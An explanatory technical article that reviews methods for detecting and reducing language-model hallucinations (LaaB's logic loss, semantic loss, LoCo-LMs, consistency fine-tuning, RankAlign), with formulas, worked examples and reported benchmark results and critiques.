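|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.125 | 1.30 | 0.32 |
| No | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.125 | 1.30 | 0.32 |
| No | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.005 | 0.51 | 0.92 |

The first two rows show the same disagreement, because a 0.2 chance that a "No" is false means the same for the answer as a 0.8 chance that a "Yes" is false. In the last row, the answer is false, but the detectors put the chance of that at only 0.3 and 0.2. Because they nearly agree, the logic loss is close to zero, and only the cross-entropy terms push them towards the truth. Mi and colleagues acknowledge that, in theory, combining the two views can't correct an answer that both get wrong.

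True labels always satisfy the rule, so two perfect detectors would have a logic loss of zero, and the loss adds no information about any answer beyond the labels. It can help only because the detectors are imperfect. The activations behind a verdict may show an error more clearly than those behind the answer, and the logic loss passes some of that signal to the answer detector.

### Balancing the two losses

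The logic loss is usually much smaller than the cross-entropy. In the Sydney case with a "Yes", the answer detector's cross-entropy is $-\ln 0.3 \approx 1.20$, and its weighted logic loss is only 0.16. To stop one from drowning out the other, Mi and colleagues compare their *gradients*, which show how strongly each loss pushes on the parameters. For every batch of training examples they multiply a detector's logic loss by

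$$\alpha = \frac{\lVert \nabla \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CE}} \rVert}{\lVert \nabla \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{Logic}} \rVert + \epsilon},$$

where both gradients are those of the detector's last layer and $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. After this step the two losses push about equally hard.

The balancing partly undoes the confidence weights. If all the weights in a batch doubled, $\alpha$ would halve and nothing would change. The weights still affect which examples in a batch count most, so each detector learns mainly from cases where the other did better.

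In a batch containing only the Sydney case with a "Yes", the weights would have no effect. The answer detector's two losses would both push its score up, and the balancing would double the force of the cross-entropy. For the verdict detector, the cross-entropy would push the score up from 0.8 and the logic loss would push it down towards 0.3 with equal force, so the score would not change. A real batch mixes many cases, so the losses won't cancel exactly, but the example shows that a weaker detector can hold back a stronger one despite the safeguard.

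### Two stages of training, one detector in use

In the first of two training stages, LaaB updates the answer detector and then the verdict detector on each batch. When one detector goes ten passes through the training set without improving on the validation data, LaaB restores its best version and freezes it while the other continues training. This lets the two learn at different speeds, which matters because a single "Yes" or "No" is a very different input from a thirty-word answer.

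The second stage starts from the best version of each detector and trains both together. Its loss is the sum of their cross-entropies and the logic loss, using the average of the two balancing factors. The formula for this stage has no confidence weights. The steps are at least a hundred times smaller than in the first stage, so the second stage works as a final adjustment. LaaB keeps the pair of detectors whose answer detector has the lowest cross-entropy on the validation data.

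After training, LaaB drops the verdict detector. To check a new answer, it runs the answer detector on the activations the model produced while writing that answer, so the model doesn't need a second prompt asking for a verdict. The logical rule isn't applied at this stage because it requires both detectors. It affects the result only through the parameters the answer detector learned in training. LaaB needs access to the activations, so a company can use it on its own model and a researcher can use it on an open one, but a customer who sees only the text can't.

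### Semantic loss

A different way to turn a rule into a loss is to ask how probable it is that the rule holds. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge*, treat a network's outputs as the probabilities of separate yes-or-no statements. They imagine drawing each statement as true or false independently, with the probability the network gives it. The *semantic loss* is minus the logarithm of the chance that the result satisfies the rule:

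$$L^s(\alpha, \mathbf{p}) \propto -\ln \sum_{\mathbf{x} \models \alpha}\ \prod_{i:\, x_i = 1} p_i \prod_{i:\, x_i = 0} (1 - p_i).$$

In this formula, $\alpha$ is the rule, and the sum covers every combination $\mathbf{x}$ of true and false statements that satisfies it. Xu and colleagues prove that, up to a constant factor, only this function meets a short list of reasonable requirements. These requirements imply that logically equivalent versions of a rule give the same loss. Penalties based on fuzzy logic, which assigns degrees of truth, can change when someone rewrites the rule in an equivalent form.

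After a "Yes", the label rule allows two combinations, both false or both true, so the semantic loss is $-\ln[ab + (1-a)(1-b)]$. In the Sydney case this is $-\ln(0.3 \times 0.8 + 0.7 \times 0.2) = -\ln 0.38 \approx 0.97$. After a "No", the loss is $-\ln[a(1-b) + (1-a)b]$.

Semantic loss equals the distance used in the projection method. Given the detectors' scores, the nearest distribution that obeys the rule keeps only the two permitted combinations and scales their probabilities up to sum to 1, which gives $0.24/0.38 \approx 63\%$ for both false and 37% for both true. Its Kullback–Leibler distance from the original distribution is again $-\ln 0.38$, so minimising the semantic loss also minimises this distance.

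LaaB's logic loss and the semantic loss differ most when the detectors agree. The table compares them after a "Yes", without LaaB's weights.

| $a$ | $b$ | LaaB's logic loss | Semantic loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.125 | 0.97 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.69 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.54 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

LaaB's loss is zero whenever the scores match, even if both detectors are undecided, whereas semantic loss reaches zero only when they agree with certainty. When both scores are exactly 0.5, semantic loss has no slope, so training wouldn't move either one. This balance is unstable. If one score rises to 0.51, the two begin to push each other towards 1, and if it dips to 0.49, they push each other towards 0. Semantic loss doesn't favour the correct end, so the push in the right direction has to come from the labels.

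Semantic loss pushes the model towards certainty because it assumes the labels are independent. An observer may be unsure whether an answer is false and still be certain that the label rule holds. But semantic loss multiplies the two probabilities as if the labels were unrelated, which gives the rule a probability of only 0.5, so uncertainty about the answer is penalized as a partial violation of the rule.

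The push is useful for some tasks. Xu and colleagues trained a network to recognise handwritten digits using 100 labelled images and many unlabelled ones. The only rule available for the unlabelled images was that each shows exactly one of the ten digits. Accuracy was 78.5% without semantic loss and 98.4% with it. Because every image does show a definite digit, a network that makes definite predictions will usually find natural boundaries between the classes. With labels for all the images, accuracy was 99.3% without semantic loss and 99.4% with it. LaaB has a label for every training example, so it is closer to this second case. Also, unlike a legible digit, a question may have no clue to its answer in the model's activations, and a detector should then be free to remain at 50%.

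### Changing the language model itself

Calanzone, Teso and Vergari (2025), in *Logically Consistent Language Models via Neuro-Symbolic Integration*, use semantic loss to train language models. They call the trained models LoCo-LMs. To estimate the probability a model assigns to a statement, they ask it a question such as "Is an albatross a bird?" and measure the probability that its next token is "yes", "true" or another affirmative word. They put these probabilities into the semantic loss for a known rule and adjust the model to reduce the loss. For the larger models they use LoRA, which leaves the original parameters fixed and trains a small number of added ones.

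One of Calanzone and colleagues' rules is that if a daffodil is a flower, it is mortal. Of the four combinations of true and false, this excludes only the one where the daffodil is a flower but isn't mortal. Suppose the model gives "flower" a probability of 0.9 and "mortal" 0.4. The excluded combination then has probability $0.9 \times 0.6 = 0.54$, and the loss is $-\ln(1 - 0.54) \approx 0.78$. Training can reduce this loss by making the model more confident that daffodils are mortal or less confident that they are flowers, and the rule doesn't determine which is right. Calanzone and colleagues therefore add the known fact that a daffodil is a flower to the rule, which leaves "flower" and "mortal" as the only permitted combination. The loss becomes $-\ln(0.9 \times 0.4) \approx 1.02$, and training now pushes both probabilities up.

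The number of combinations doubles with each added statement, so adding them up one by one soon becomes impractical. Calanzone and colleagues first compile each rule into a circuit, a compact sequence of sums and products that gives the same total. For the rules in their main experiment, compiling the circuit and calculating the loss together took about 2.5 milliseconds.

They tested the method on BeliefBank, a collection of simple facts and rules about animals, plants and objects. The training facts covered seven entities and the test facts 85. The first model was Macaw-Large, a question-answering model with 770 million parameters. Without further training, its F1 score for judging the test facts was 0.81, and it satisfied 83% of the implications. Training with semantic loss on the facts that serve as premises raised these figures to 0.96 and 99%. An outside program that revises the model's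 replies to make them consistent, in effect a hard constraint applied when the model is used, reached 0.91 and 91%.

Ordinary training on the same facts gave an F1 score of only 0.03, but this gap overstates the advantage of semantic loss, because about 90% of the facts were false and the ordinarily trained model had learned to call almost everything false. When both methods had access to 75% of all the training facts, including the conclusions of the rules, ordinary training scored 0.97 and semantic loss 0.95, and both models satisfied 98% of the implications. As with the digits, the rule helped most when labels were scarce.

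Llama-2-7B's results show how narrowly a model can learn a rule. The table gives its F1 score on facts and the share of cases in which its verdicts were consistent with each other. The negation rule requires the model to accept exactly one of a statement and its negation.

| Training | Facts (F1) | Implications kept | Negations kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.27 | 45% | 34% |
| Negation rule only | 0.22 | 14% | 48% |
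| Implication rule only | 0.98 | 99% | 1% |
| Both, in both directions | 0.75 | 76% | 82% |

The model trained on implications judged facts almost perfectly but gave a statement and its negation the same verdict 99% of the time. It had apparently learned to recognise the subject and property while ignoring the word "not". Only the combined rule produced a model that did reasonably well on everything. Calanzone and colleagues report no loss of fluency, although the combined training raised Llama-2-7B's *perplexity*, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, from 52 to 62, compared with 117 after ordinary training on the facts.

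These rules all connect one verdict with another. The label rule is harder to handle with semantic loss because it connects a verdict with an answer that the model has written freely. The probability of each word depends on the words before it, so the probability that a whole text satisfies a rule is a sum over an enormous number of possible texts. *A Pseudo-Semantic Loss for Autoregressive Models with Logical Constraints* (2023) makes the calculation feasible by approximating this sum with a simplified distribution around one text that the model has produced. The method made GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, produce less toxic text.

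The benefit of a soft penalty also depends on how much the rule excludes. *Auto-Formalizing Neuro-Symbolic Predictors* (2026) compared networks with and without semantic loss on 18 tasks whose rules language models had translated into logic. On seven tasks, fewer than 70% of the unconstrained network's predictions satisfied the correct rule, and on sudoku only 11% did. Even so, when the translated rule was right, adding semantic loss changed the average F1 score by at most 0.02, except on sudoku, where it rose by 0.11 to 0.15. The paper suggests that ordinary training already teaches a network to avoid most invalid combinations.

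The label rule excludes two of the four possible combinations, a much weaker constraint than Sudoku's rules, which exclude nearly every way of filling the grid. LaaB's detectors also already learn from labels that obey the rule. These are reasons to expect a modest improvement, and LaaB's average gains are at most about two points of macro F1.

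## How much does the rule improve a hallucination detector, and why?

Mi and colleagues tested LaaB on four open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters and four sets of questions. TriviaQA contains trivia questions, NQ_Open real search queries, and MMLU multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects. The fourth set is the question-answering part of HaluEval, a benchmark for hallucination detection. For each model and question set, they trained one answer detector on the labels alone and another with LaaB. Both detectors used the same training answers, and the scores below come from separate test answers.

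They did this with three existing detectors, one for each kind of signal LaaB can use. SAPLMA uses hidden states, Logits Lens token probabilities from every layer, and Lookback Lens attention. SAPLMA scored highest overall, and the table shows its averages across the four question sets.

| Model | Macro F1, plain | Macro F1, with LaaB | Accuracy, plain | Accuracy, with LaaB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
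| Llama-3.1-8B | 73.9 | 75.2 | 75.4% | 77.5% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 72.8 | 73.9 | 79.7% | 81.5% |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 74.9 | 76.4 | 78.2% | 80.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 73.9 | 74.8 | 74.9% | 75.8% |

LaaB added 0.9 to 1.5 points of macro F1. Averaged over the four models, the share of answers that SAPLMA misjudged fell from about 23% to 21%. Logits Lens and Lookback Lens each gained about 1.2 points of macro F1. An appendix reports gains of 1.2 points for LapEigvals, which analyses attention as a network of links between tokens, and 0.7 for TSV, which alters the model's activations to separate true answers from false ones.

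These gains are small compared with the benefit of training a detector. Verdicts alone averaged a macro F1 of 61.0 across the four models. SelfCheckGPT, which samples 15 answers to the same question and looks for contradictions, averaged 67.8. SAPLMA averaged 73.9 without LaaB and 75.1 with it.

Across three main detectors, four models and four question sets, LaaB raised macro F1 in 40 of 48 comparisons, lowered it in seven and left it unchanged in one. On MMLU, Lookback Lens dropped from 72.7 to 71.0 with Llama-3.1-8B, and Logits Lens dropped from 62.4 to 60.2 with Llama-3.1-70B. SAPLMA improved in all 16 of its comparisons, but in five of them by less than 0.25 points. Differences that small could easily be noise, since the NQ_Open test sets have only about 650 answers each, so a single answer changes accuracy by about 0.15 points, and Mi and colleagues report one score per comparison without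 error bars. The overall direction is more convincing, because 40 rises out of 48 would be hard to get by chance, even though many of the comparisons share the same questions.

### Fewer false alarms and fewer hits

Accuracy usually rose by more than macro F1. That can happen when a detector shifts its predictions towards the more common class, and the published scores are enough to check whether it did. Let $A$ be the accuracy and $M$ the macro F1, both as fractions. Let $s$ be the share of answers that the detector flags as false plus the share that really are false. The F1 score for false answers falls short of 1 by $(1-A)/s$, and the F1 score for correct answers falls short by $(1-A)/(2-s)$. Averaging the two shortfalls gives

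$$1 - M = \frac{1-A}{s(2-s)}.$$

Solving for $s$ gives the share of answers flagged, which in turn gives the hits and false alarms. The table shows the results for SAPLMA on Llama-3.1-8B, assuming the test answers contain the same share of false answers as the full question sets.

| Question set | Answers that are false | False answers caught, plain | False answers caught, with LaaB | Correct answers flagged, plain | Correct answers flagged, with LaaB |
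|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 28% | 81% | 76% | 20% | 16% |
| MMLU | 35% | 78% | 72% | 33% | 26% |
| NQ_Open | 33% | 71% | 58% | 23% | 14% |
| HaluEval | 58% | 73% | 79% | 20% | 24% |

On the three sets where most answers are correct, the detector trained with LaaB raised fewer false alarms but also missed more hallucinations. On HaluEval, where most answers are false, it flagged more of both kinds. Llama-3.1-70B's answers to TriviaQA show the same shift. About 86.2% of them are correct. Plain SAPLMA judged 83.1% of the test answers correctly and SAPLMA with LaaB 86.2%, which is about the accuracy of a detector that never flags anything. (Its macro F1 of 73.2 is still far above the 46 that such a detector would get.)

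A developer could produce a similar shift without LaaB by changing the plain detector's threshold, the score above which it flags an answer. Part of the gain may therefore come from a better-placed threshold rather than better separation of false answers from correct ones. AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a random false answer a higher score than a random correct one, would help to distinguish these explanations because it doesn't depend on the threshold. Mi and colleagues report only accuracy and macro F1, and they describe tuning a threshold only for detectors that sample several answers.

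### Unfamiliar questions and longer answers

The gains were larger when the detector was tested on a kind of question it had not trained on. Mi and colleagues used answers from Llama-3.1-8B, training detectors on three of the question sets and testing them on the fourth. SAPLMA's macro F1 rose from 73.9 to 78.2 on TriviaQA and by 2.6 to 3.1 points on each of the other sets. Its average gain was 3.2 points, compared with 1.3 when it was trained and tested on the same kind of question. Scores fell in two of the 12 comparisons, by 1.5 points for Lookback Lens on TriviaQA and by 1.6 for Logits Lens on MMLU.

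One possible explanation is that a detector trained on one set of questions learns cues that work only on those questions. If such a cue appears in the activations behind the answer but not in those behind the verdict, training for agreement should reduce the detector's reliance on it. That would help in practice, because users ask questions that no developer has collected. But on MMLU, plain SAPLMA scored 70.0 after training on MMLU questions and 56.2 without them, and LaaB recovered only a small part of that loss, raising the lower score to 59.3.

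LaaB also raised accuracy for most answer lengths, but tended to help more with answers of over 20 tokens. The largest rise was for MMLU answers of over 30 tokens. Mi and colleagues suggest this is because a verdict condenses the assessment of a whole answer into one word, while the signals from a long answer are scattered and noisy. Their prompt asked for concise answers, though, so a long answer here may be only a sentence or two. They leave whole articles to future work.

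They also compared LaaB's predictions with those of answer and verdict detectors trained separately. LaaB often corrected the answer detector's mistakes when the verdict detector had been right, and usually kept the answer detector's correct predictions when the verdict detector had been wrong. It also got a few cases right that both had got wrong. In their analysis, they suggest that the logical constraint may have helped with these cases, but in the limitations section they credit the training on true labels. Retraining a network from a different random start also changes some of its predictions, so some of these corrections would probably have happened without LaaB.

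### What the verdict detector knows

LaaB normally discards the verdict detector after training. Mi and colleagues also tried keeping it, either alone or alongside the answer detector. The table gives the average macro F1 for Llama-3.1-8B.

| Signal | Plain answer detector | Answer detector with LaaB | Verdict detector alone | Both detectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden states (SAPLMA) | 73.9 | 75.2 | 73.5 | 75.7 |
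| Token probabilities (Logits Lens) | 68.2 | 70.0 | 54.9 | 70.0 |
| Attention (Lookback Lens) | 72.0 | 73.5 | 67.8 | 72.0 |

With hidden states, the verdict detector did almost as well as the plain answer detector. The same model's verdicts alone scored only 61.2, so the activations behind a "Yes" or "No" contain much more information about whether the answer is correct than the word does. With token probabilities, the verdict detector was much weaker. On NQ_Open, its accuracy was 67%, the same as the share of correct answers, and its macro F1 was 41, so it must have labeled nearly every answer as correct.

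Using both detectors requires a second prompt for every answer, and with hidden states, combining them added only half a point. Mi and colleagues conclude that the answer detector already captures most of what the verdict detector can contribute. That is plausible for hidden states, but with attention, the combination scored 63.7 on MMLU, compared with 71.0 for the answer detector alone. The verdict detector seems to have been too weak there to be worth averaging in.

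### A second view of the same answer

LaaB adds another set of inputs, taken from the model's activations as it judges its answer, and a penalty for disagreement between the detectors. None of its gain can come from extra labels, because the rule adds no information beyond the answers' labels.

Inputs that are available in training but not in use are called *privileged information*. *On the Capacity Limits of Privileged ERM* (2023) gives the example of a classifier for low-resolution images that can learn from high-resolution versions during training. *Quantifying the Value of Privileged Information Using a PAC-Bayesian Approach* (2026) explains that this information can change how a predictor learns but not which inputs it has afterwards. SAPLMA reads the same kind of activations with and without LaaB, so any real improvement must come from better use of the signals already in them. An improvement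 is not guaranteed. *On the Capacity Limits of Privileged ERM* analyses a method that trains on ordinary and privileged information with a joint loss, and finds that its worst-case guarantees require the classifiers for the privileged part to be simple, whereas LaaB's hidden-state verdict detector has about 1.1 million parameters.

The idea that two views can improve each other goes back to co-training. In *Combining Labeled and Unlabeled Data with Co-Training*, Blum and Mitchell (1998) trained two classifiers to find the course pages among 1,051 web pages from university computer science departments, starting from only 12 labelled examples. One classifier used the words on each page, and the other used the words in links pointing to it. In each of 30 rounds, each classifier labelled the four pages it was most confident about and added them to a shared training set. Compared with training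 on the 12 examples alone, co-training reduced the page classifier's error rate from 12.9% to 6.2%, but the link classifier's only from 12.4% to 11.6%. A classifier that never labelled anything a course page would have had an error rate of 22%.

Agreement can help choose between the pairs of classifiers that training might produce, with one classifier for each view. If each view contains enough information to determine the label, the two correct classifiers always agree, so if a pair disagrees about any page, at least one of its classifiers is wrong. Finding these disagreements doesn't require labels, so unlabelled pages can rule out some pairs, and fewer labelled pages are needed to choose among the rest.

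How much they narrow it depends on how different the views are. If the two views were identical, two copies of a bad classifier would agree on everything. The best case is when the views are independent once the label is known. Among course pages, for example, the words on a page would then give no clue to the words in links to it. One classifier's mistakes are then like random noise to the other, which can learn despite it. Blum and Mitchell point out that even in this case, four pairs of classifiers agree on every page: the correct pair, its opposite, a pair that accepts everything and a pair that rejects everything. Choosing the correct pair takes some outside knowledge, though a predictor slightly better than chance is enough.

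The same condition applies to hallucination detectors. Suppose two detectors each judge 75% of answers correctly. If their errors are independent, they disagree on 37.5% of the answers, and when they agree they are right 90% of the time. If they make exactly the same mistakes, they never disagree, and they are right only 75% of the time.

LaaB's two views are probably partly independent. Both sets of activations come from the same model, and the model reads the question and the answer before giving its verdict. If the model has learned something false, both detectors may find nothing unusual in the activations. But Davidson and colleagues' experiments with invented facts showed that models can recognise facts they can't produce, so judging an answer must draw on partly different information from producing one.

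Co-training also gets its benefit from unlabelled examples, whereas LaaB's experiments use a label for every training answer. The basic logic loss needs only the verdict and the two detectors' scores, so developers could apply it to answers that nobody has checked. They would have to leave out the confidence weights, which use true labels. LaaB might help more when labels are scarce, as semantic loss did with handwritten digits.

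### Agreement without a second view

Mi and colleagues describe their training method as a form of mutual learning, which doesn't need different views. In *Deep Mutual Learning*, Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2018) trained pairs of image classifiers on the same images and labels. Each network learned to predict the labels and to match the other's probabilities. On CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 categories, a small network reached 69.0% accuracy when trained alone, and two of these networks trained together reached 71.2% and 70.8%. Training with a weaker network could also help, as a network with 36.5 million parameters improved from 78.7% to 80.3% when trained with one that had 3.3 million.

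The networks soon predict the right label for each training image, but they start from different random parameters, so they rank the wrong categories differently. According to Zhang and colleagues, learning these rankings from each other makes the networks less certain and helps them work better on new images. A hallucination detector has only two categories, so it can learn its partner's confidence but not a ranking of wrong categories. This may make mutual learning less useful for detectors. On CIFAR-10, which has ten categories, the gains were 0.2 to 0.9 points, compared with 0.3 to 3.7 on CIFAR-100, although the CIFAR-10 networks also had less room to improve.

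These image classifiers were trained without verdicts or a logical rule, yet many improved as much as LaaB's detectors. Some of LaaB's improvement could therefore come simply from training two networks to agree.

### Controls that would isolate the rule

This kind of confusion is common in research on privileged information. *Rethinking Knowledge Transfer in Learning Using Privileged Information* (Provodin, Katsimerou and colleagues, 2024) found that reported gains often came from peculiarities of the data or changes to the model's design. LaaB adds a second network, a second set of inputs, an agreement penalty and an extra stage of training to a plain detector, all at once. Mi and colleagues tested variants that change which detector makes the final prediction, but not how the detectors learn. Their paper and its appendices don't include a version without the logic loss or any of the controls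 below.

The simplest control would be to train two answer detectors from different random starts, using no information from the verdicts, and penalise them for disagreeing. If they improved as much as LaaB's detectors, the verdicts would be unnecessary.

Another control would give a single detector the joined activations behind the answer and the verdict. This would show how much the verdict's activations add without an agreement penalty. The detector would need a verdict for every new answer, so the fair comparison is with the version of LaaB that keeps both detectors. *PARALLAX* (2026), a comparison of hallucination detectors, uses a similar control. One of its detectors uses the differences between a model's layers, and the control joins the same layers without subtracting them.

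Distillation, in which one network learns to imitate another's probabilities, could replace the rule. One network, the teacher, would learn to predict whether the answer is false directly from the verdict's activations, and an answer detector would then imitate the teacher. *Quantifying the Value of Privileged Information Using a PAC-Bayesian Approach* describes this general method. If it matched LaaB, there would be no need to predict the verdict's correctness and convert the result. A fair test should also let the two networks learn from each other. On CIFAR-100, Zhang and colleagues found that a small network reached 69.5% accuracy by imitating a fixed larger one and 70.7% when the two trained together.

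A further test could keep the rule but scramble the pairs, giving each answer the verdict activations of another answer with the same label and the same verdict. Every pair would still satisfy the rule, but the verdict's activations would no longer contain anything specific to the question. If the gain remained, it couldn't depend on information specific to the model's judgment of that answer. Training with a deliberately wrong rule would be less informative. The penalty would push the detectors' scores apart after a "Yes" and together after a "No", contradicting the labels of every training example. Because LaaB gives the penalty about as much weight as the labels, the detectors would almost certainly get worse. That would confirm that the penalty affects training without explaining why the right rule helps.

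### Limits of the method

Mi and colleagues don't report how often the trained detectors still contradict each other, so it is unclear how much more consistent they became, or whether they improved most where their agreement increased most.

The forced choice between "Yes" and "No" probably does the most harm on questions the model can't answer, which are also questions where it is likely to hallucinate. Its verdicts on these questions are close to guesses, so whether they are right is partly luck, and the verdict detector has little to learn from.

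LaaB needs access to a model's activations. It also needs a new detector for each model, because activations differ between models. Mi and colleagues used between about 3,300 and 10,800 labelled answers per model and question set. All four of their models date from 2024, and none was built to reason at length before answering. Newer models often check their work while writing an answer, so the activations behind a separate verdict may add less information.

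## Can a model be trained to prefer the answers it would approve?

LaaB flags false answers but leaves the model unchanged. Training the model could do more, because models hold some knowledge that almost never appears in their answers. *Inside-Out* (2025) trained a linear classifier to judge question-answer pairs from a model's internal activations. For 9% of the questions, the classifier scored the correct answer above every wrong candidate, yet the model didn't produce that answer once in 1,000 attempts. This shows that a model's answers can be worse than its internal information allows, but not that the model's own "Yes" or "No" verdicts would have been right, since the classifier did the judging.

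### Fine-tuning on pairs that agree

In 2023, Li and colleagues proposed *consistency fine-tuning*. A model answers questions and then judges its answers. A filter discards every pair in which the answer and the verdict conflict, and fine-tuning on the remaining pairs makes both their answers and their verdicts more probable. The fine-tuned model generates new pairs for the next round, but each round of training starts from the original model. The method uses no ground truth and is an approximate form of projection.

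Li and colleagues kept their benchmark's randomised questions, so a model couldn't pass the filter by approving everything. They trained Alpaca-30B for three rounds, and the table shows percentages before and after. The measure of answer quality varies by task, with GPT-4 grading the persona, style and harmful-question tasks.

| Task | Consistency | Answer quality | Verdict accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
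| Arithmetic | 62.9 → 96.5 | 66.8 → 72.7 | 74.3 → 82.9 |
| Equation | 71.2 → 97.0 | 44.1 → 47.5 | 97.0 → 96.3 |
| Persona | 49.0 → 98.0 | 41.8 → 83.7 | 81.7 → 99.6 |
| Trivia | 79.9 → 96.4 | 66.3 → 67.5 | 65.4 → 69.6 |
| Style | 75.9 → 93.9 | 89.2 → 88.4 | 75.4 → 85.3 |
| Harmful questions | 51.6 → 82.8 | 75.4 → 83.7 | 85.7 → 96.7 |
| Average | 65.1 → 94.1 | 63.9 → 73.9 | 79.9 → 88.4 |

(Alpaca starts higher on arithmetic and equations here than in the benchmark because this time it wrote out its working.) Training on the unfiltered pairs left average consistency at 63.4%, so the filter was necessary. Training on trivia questions also raised consistency on real search queries, from 71% to 86%.

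Answer quality improved much less than consistency, and most of its average gain came from the persona task. Without that task, the average gain is 3.6 points. On the equation task, quality rose to 63.1% after the first round and fell to 47.5% by the third, while consistency kept rising from 82% to 97%.

The trivia result also depends on the form of the verdict. In the main test, the model picked its answer out of two options. When it had to judge a single answer true or false, fine-tuning raised consistency only from 51.3% to 54.5%, where guessing would give 50%. That version is the closest to an ordinary "Yes" or "No" verdict, so the trivia score of 96% is little evidence of whether a model would stop contradicting itself when asked for one.

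### Why filtering can improve answers

A filter can favour correct answers without using ground truth. On arithmetic, 66% of Alpaca-30B's answers were correct before filtering and 83% after. The odds of a correct answer rose from about 1.9 to 4.9, so correct answers passed the filter about 2.5 times as often as wrong ones.

For the smaller Alpaca-7B, filtering raised the share of correct answers only from 39.3% to 42.7%, because correct answers passed the filter just 1.15 times as often as wrong ones. Training raised the model's consistency on arithmetic from 50% to 86%, but its answers became slightly less accurate, at 37%. Li and colleagues suggest that a small model's answers and verdicts start out too poor for the filtered pairs to teach it much. On trivia, Alpaca-7B's answer score fell from 62.6 to 50.4, even though its verdicts improved.

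If a model judges much better than it answers, or the reverse, the pairs that survive the filter mostly reflect the stronger role, and training improves only the weaker one. Li and colleagues saw this on trivia and style, where the verdicts improved and the answers didn't. Both roles can improve when each catches the other's mistakes, as on arithmetic.

### RankAlign replaces the match with a ranking

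Consistency fine-tuning checks only whether an answer and its verdict match. In the RankAlign experiments, Rodriguez and colleagues found that this agreement can rise without a model's generator and validator scores becoming more correlated. After they applied a version of consistency fine-tuning to Gemma-2-2B, the share of its own answers that the model approved on the synonym task rose from 41.5% to 93.4%, but the correlation between its two sets of scores fell from 0.58 to 0.55. On trivia, approval rose from 80.9% to 99.9%, and the correlation stayed at about 0.20. The trivia data contained only correct answers, so the model may have learned to say "Yes" every time.

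RankAlign's measure covers all candidates, which matters when people use a model to judge text from other sources. The measure is a correlation over a whole set of candidates, so it doesn't determine exactly what log-odds a single candidate should get. RankAlign therefore trains on pairs of candidates and requires only that the model rank each pair in the same order in both roles.

Take two question-answer pairs, and call the one whose answer the model is more likely to generate $w$ and the other $l$. If $x_w$ and $x_l$ are the prompts asking whether those answers are correct, the loss for the pair is

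$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\log p(\text{Yes} \mid x_w) - \log p(\text{Yes} \mid x_l)]\big),$$

where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ and $\beta$ sets how sharply the loss reacts to differences. With $\beta = 1$, this equals $\ln(1 + a_l/a_w)$, where $a_w$ and $a_l$ are the two approval probabilities. If the model approves the likelier answer with probability 0.3 and the less likely one with 0.9, the loss is $\ln 4 \approx 1.39$. Swapping the two approval probabilities would reduce it to 0.29. Training uses only pairs in which one answer is clearly more probable than the other, by a factor of at least about 12.

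This version trains the model's verdicts to follow its answers. Rodriguez and colleagues also tested the reverse, RankAlign-V2G ("validator to generator"), which trains the model to rank answers in the same order as its verdicts do. Only RankAlign-V2G directly trains a model to prefer the answers it would approve.

The table compares the methods on Gemma-2-2B, with correlations and answer scores multiplied by 100. The answer score is the average of 1 divided by the correct answer's rank among all possible next tokens, so a model that always ranks the correct answer first scores 100 and one that always ranks it second scores 50. On trivia, the correlation covers only correct answers.

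| Training | Categories: correlation | Categories: answer score | Trivia: correlation | Trivia: answer score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.4 | 19.4 | 19.4 | 52.8 |
| Plain fine-tuning on correct answers | 86.7 | 72.7 | 18.4 | 59.3 |
| Consistency fine-tuning | 73.0 | 66.1 | 20.1 | 59.3 |
| RankAlign | 94.2 | 22.1 | 56.8 | 9.6 |
| RankAlign-V2G | 87.1 | 43.1 | 29.9 | 17.0 |

RankAlign raised the correlation by an average of 31.8 points across models and tasks. On categories, the correlation rose from 75.9 to 93.3 even when the test shared no words with the training data. Rodriguez and colleagues suggest that RankAlign beat the reverse variant because a model's probabilities for answers are better calibrated than those for verdicts.

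The effect on the answers was mixed. On categories, RankAlign-V2G more than doubled the answer score and made wrong answers slightly less likely. Plain fine-tuning raised correct answers even more, but it also made wrong ones much more likely. On trivia, RankAlign-V2G cut the answer score from 52.8 to 17.0. A likely reason is that it can pair answers to different questions. Every trivia answer in the data was correct, so the lower-ranked answer in each pair was also correct, and training could make it less probable.

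The main version of RankAlign trained only the verdicts, but it also damaged Gemma's trivia answers, which the same parameters produce. With Llama-3.2-3B, it had a negligible effect on the trivia answer score.

Another weakness of a ranking loss is that its formula depends only on the ratio of the two approval probabilities, so 0.03 and 0.01 give the same loss as 0.9 and 0.3. All the probabilities can therefore fall together without penalty. Before training, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct approved 64.3% of correct trivia answers. After RankAlign, it approved none of them in its bare verdicts, even though the correlation, one measure of consistency, had risen from 19.3 to 65.4.

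### Why a correct answer can be improbable

Both RankAlign and consistency fine-tuning treat a low generator probability as a sign of doubt, but it may only reflect how rarely people use a phrase. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) described this problem in *Surface Form Competition* for multiple-choice tests that pick the most probable option. Since the probabilities of all possible strings add up to 1, different names for the same thing, such as "computer" and "PC", compete for probability. A correct option can score below a wrong one because some of its probability goes to synonyms that aren't on the list. Holtzman and colleagues compensated by reweighting each option according to its prior probability in that type of task.

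This competition can't always change the model's choice. *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) shows that it can't when the probability outside the listed options is smaller than the gap between the top two. Suppose "puddle" has a probability of 0.55, the correct option, "whirlpool bath", has 0.35, and all strings outside the list share the remaining 0.10. Even if all of that 0.10 went to "whirlpool bath", "puddle" would still win. If the figures were 0.30, 0.20 and 0.50, competition could explain the wrong choice. This limit applies only to the top choice, though. A method that compares every candidate also depends on the order of the improbable ones, where small amounts of missing probability matter more.

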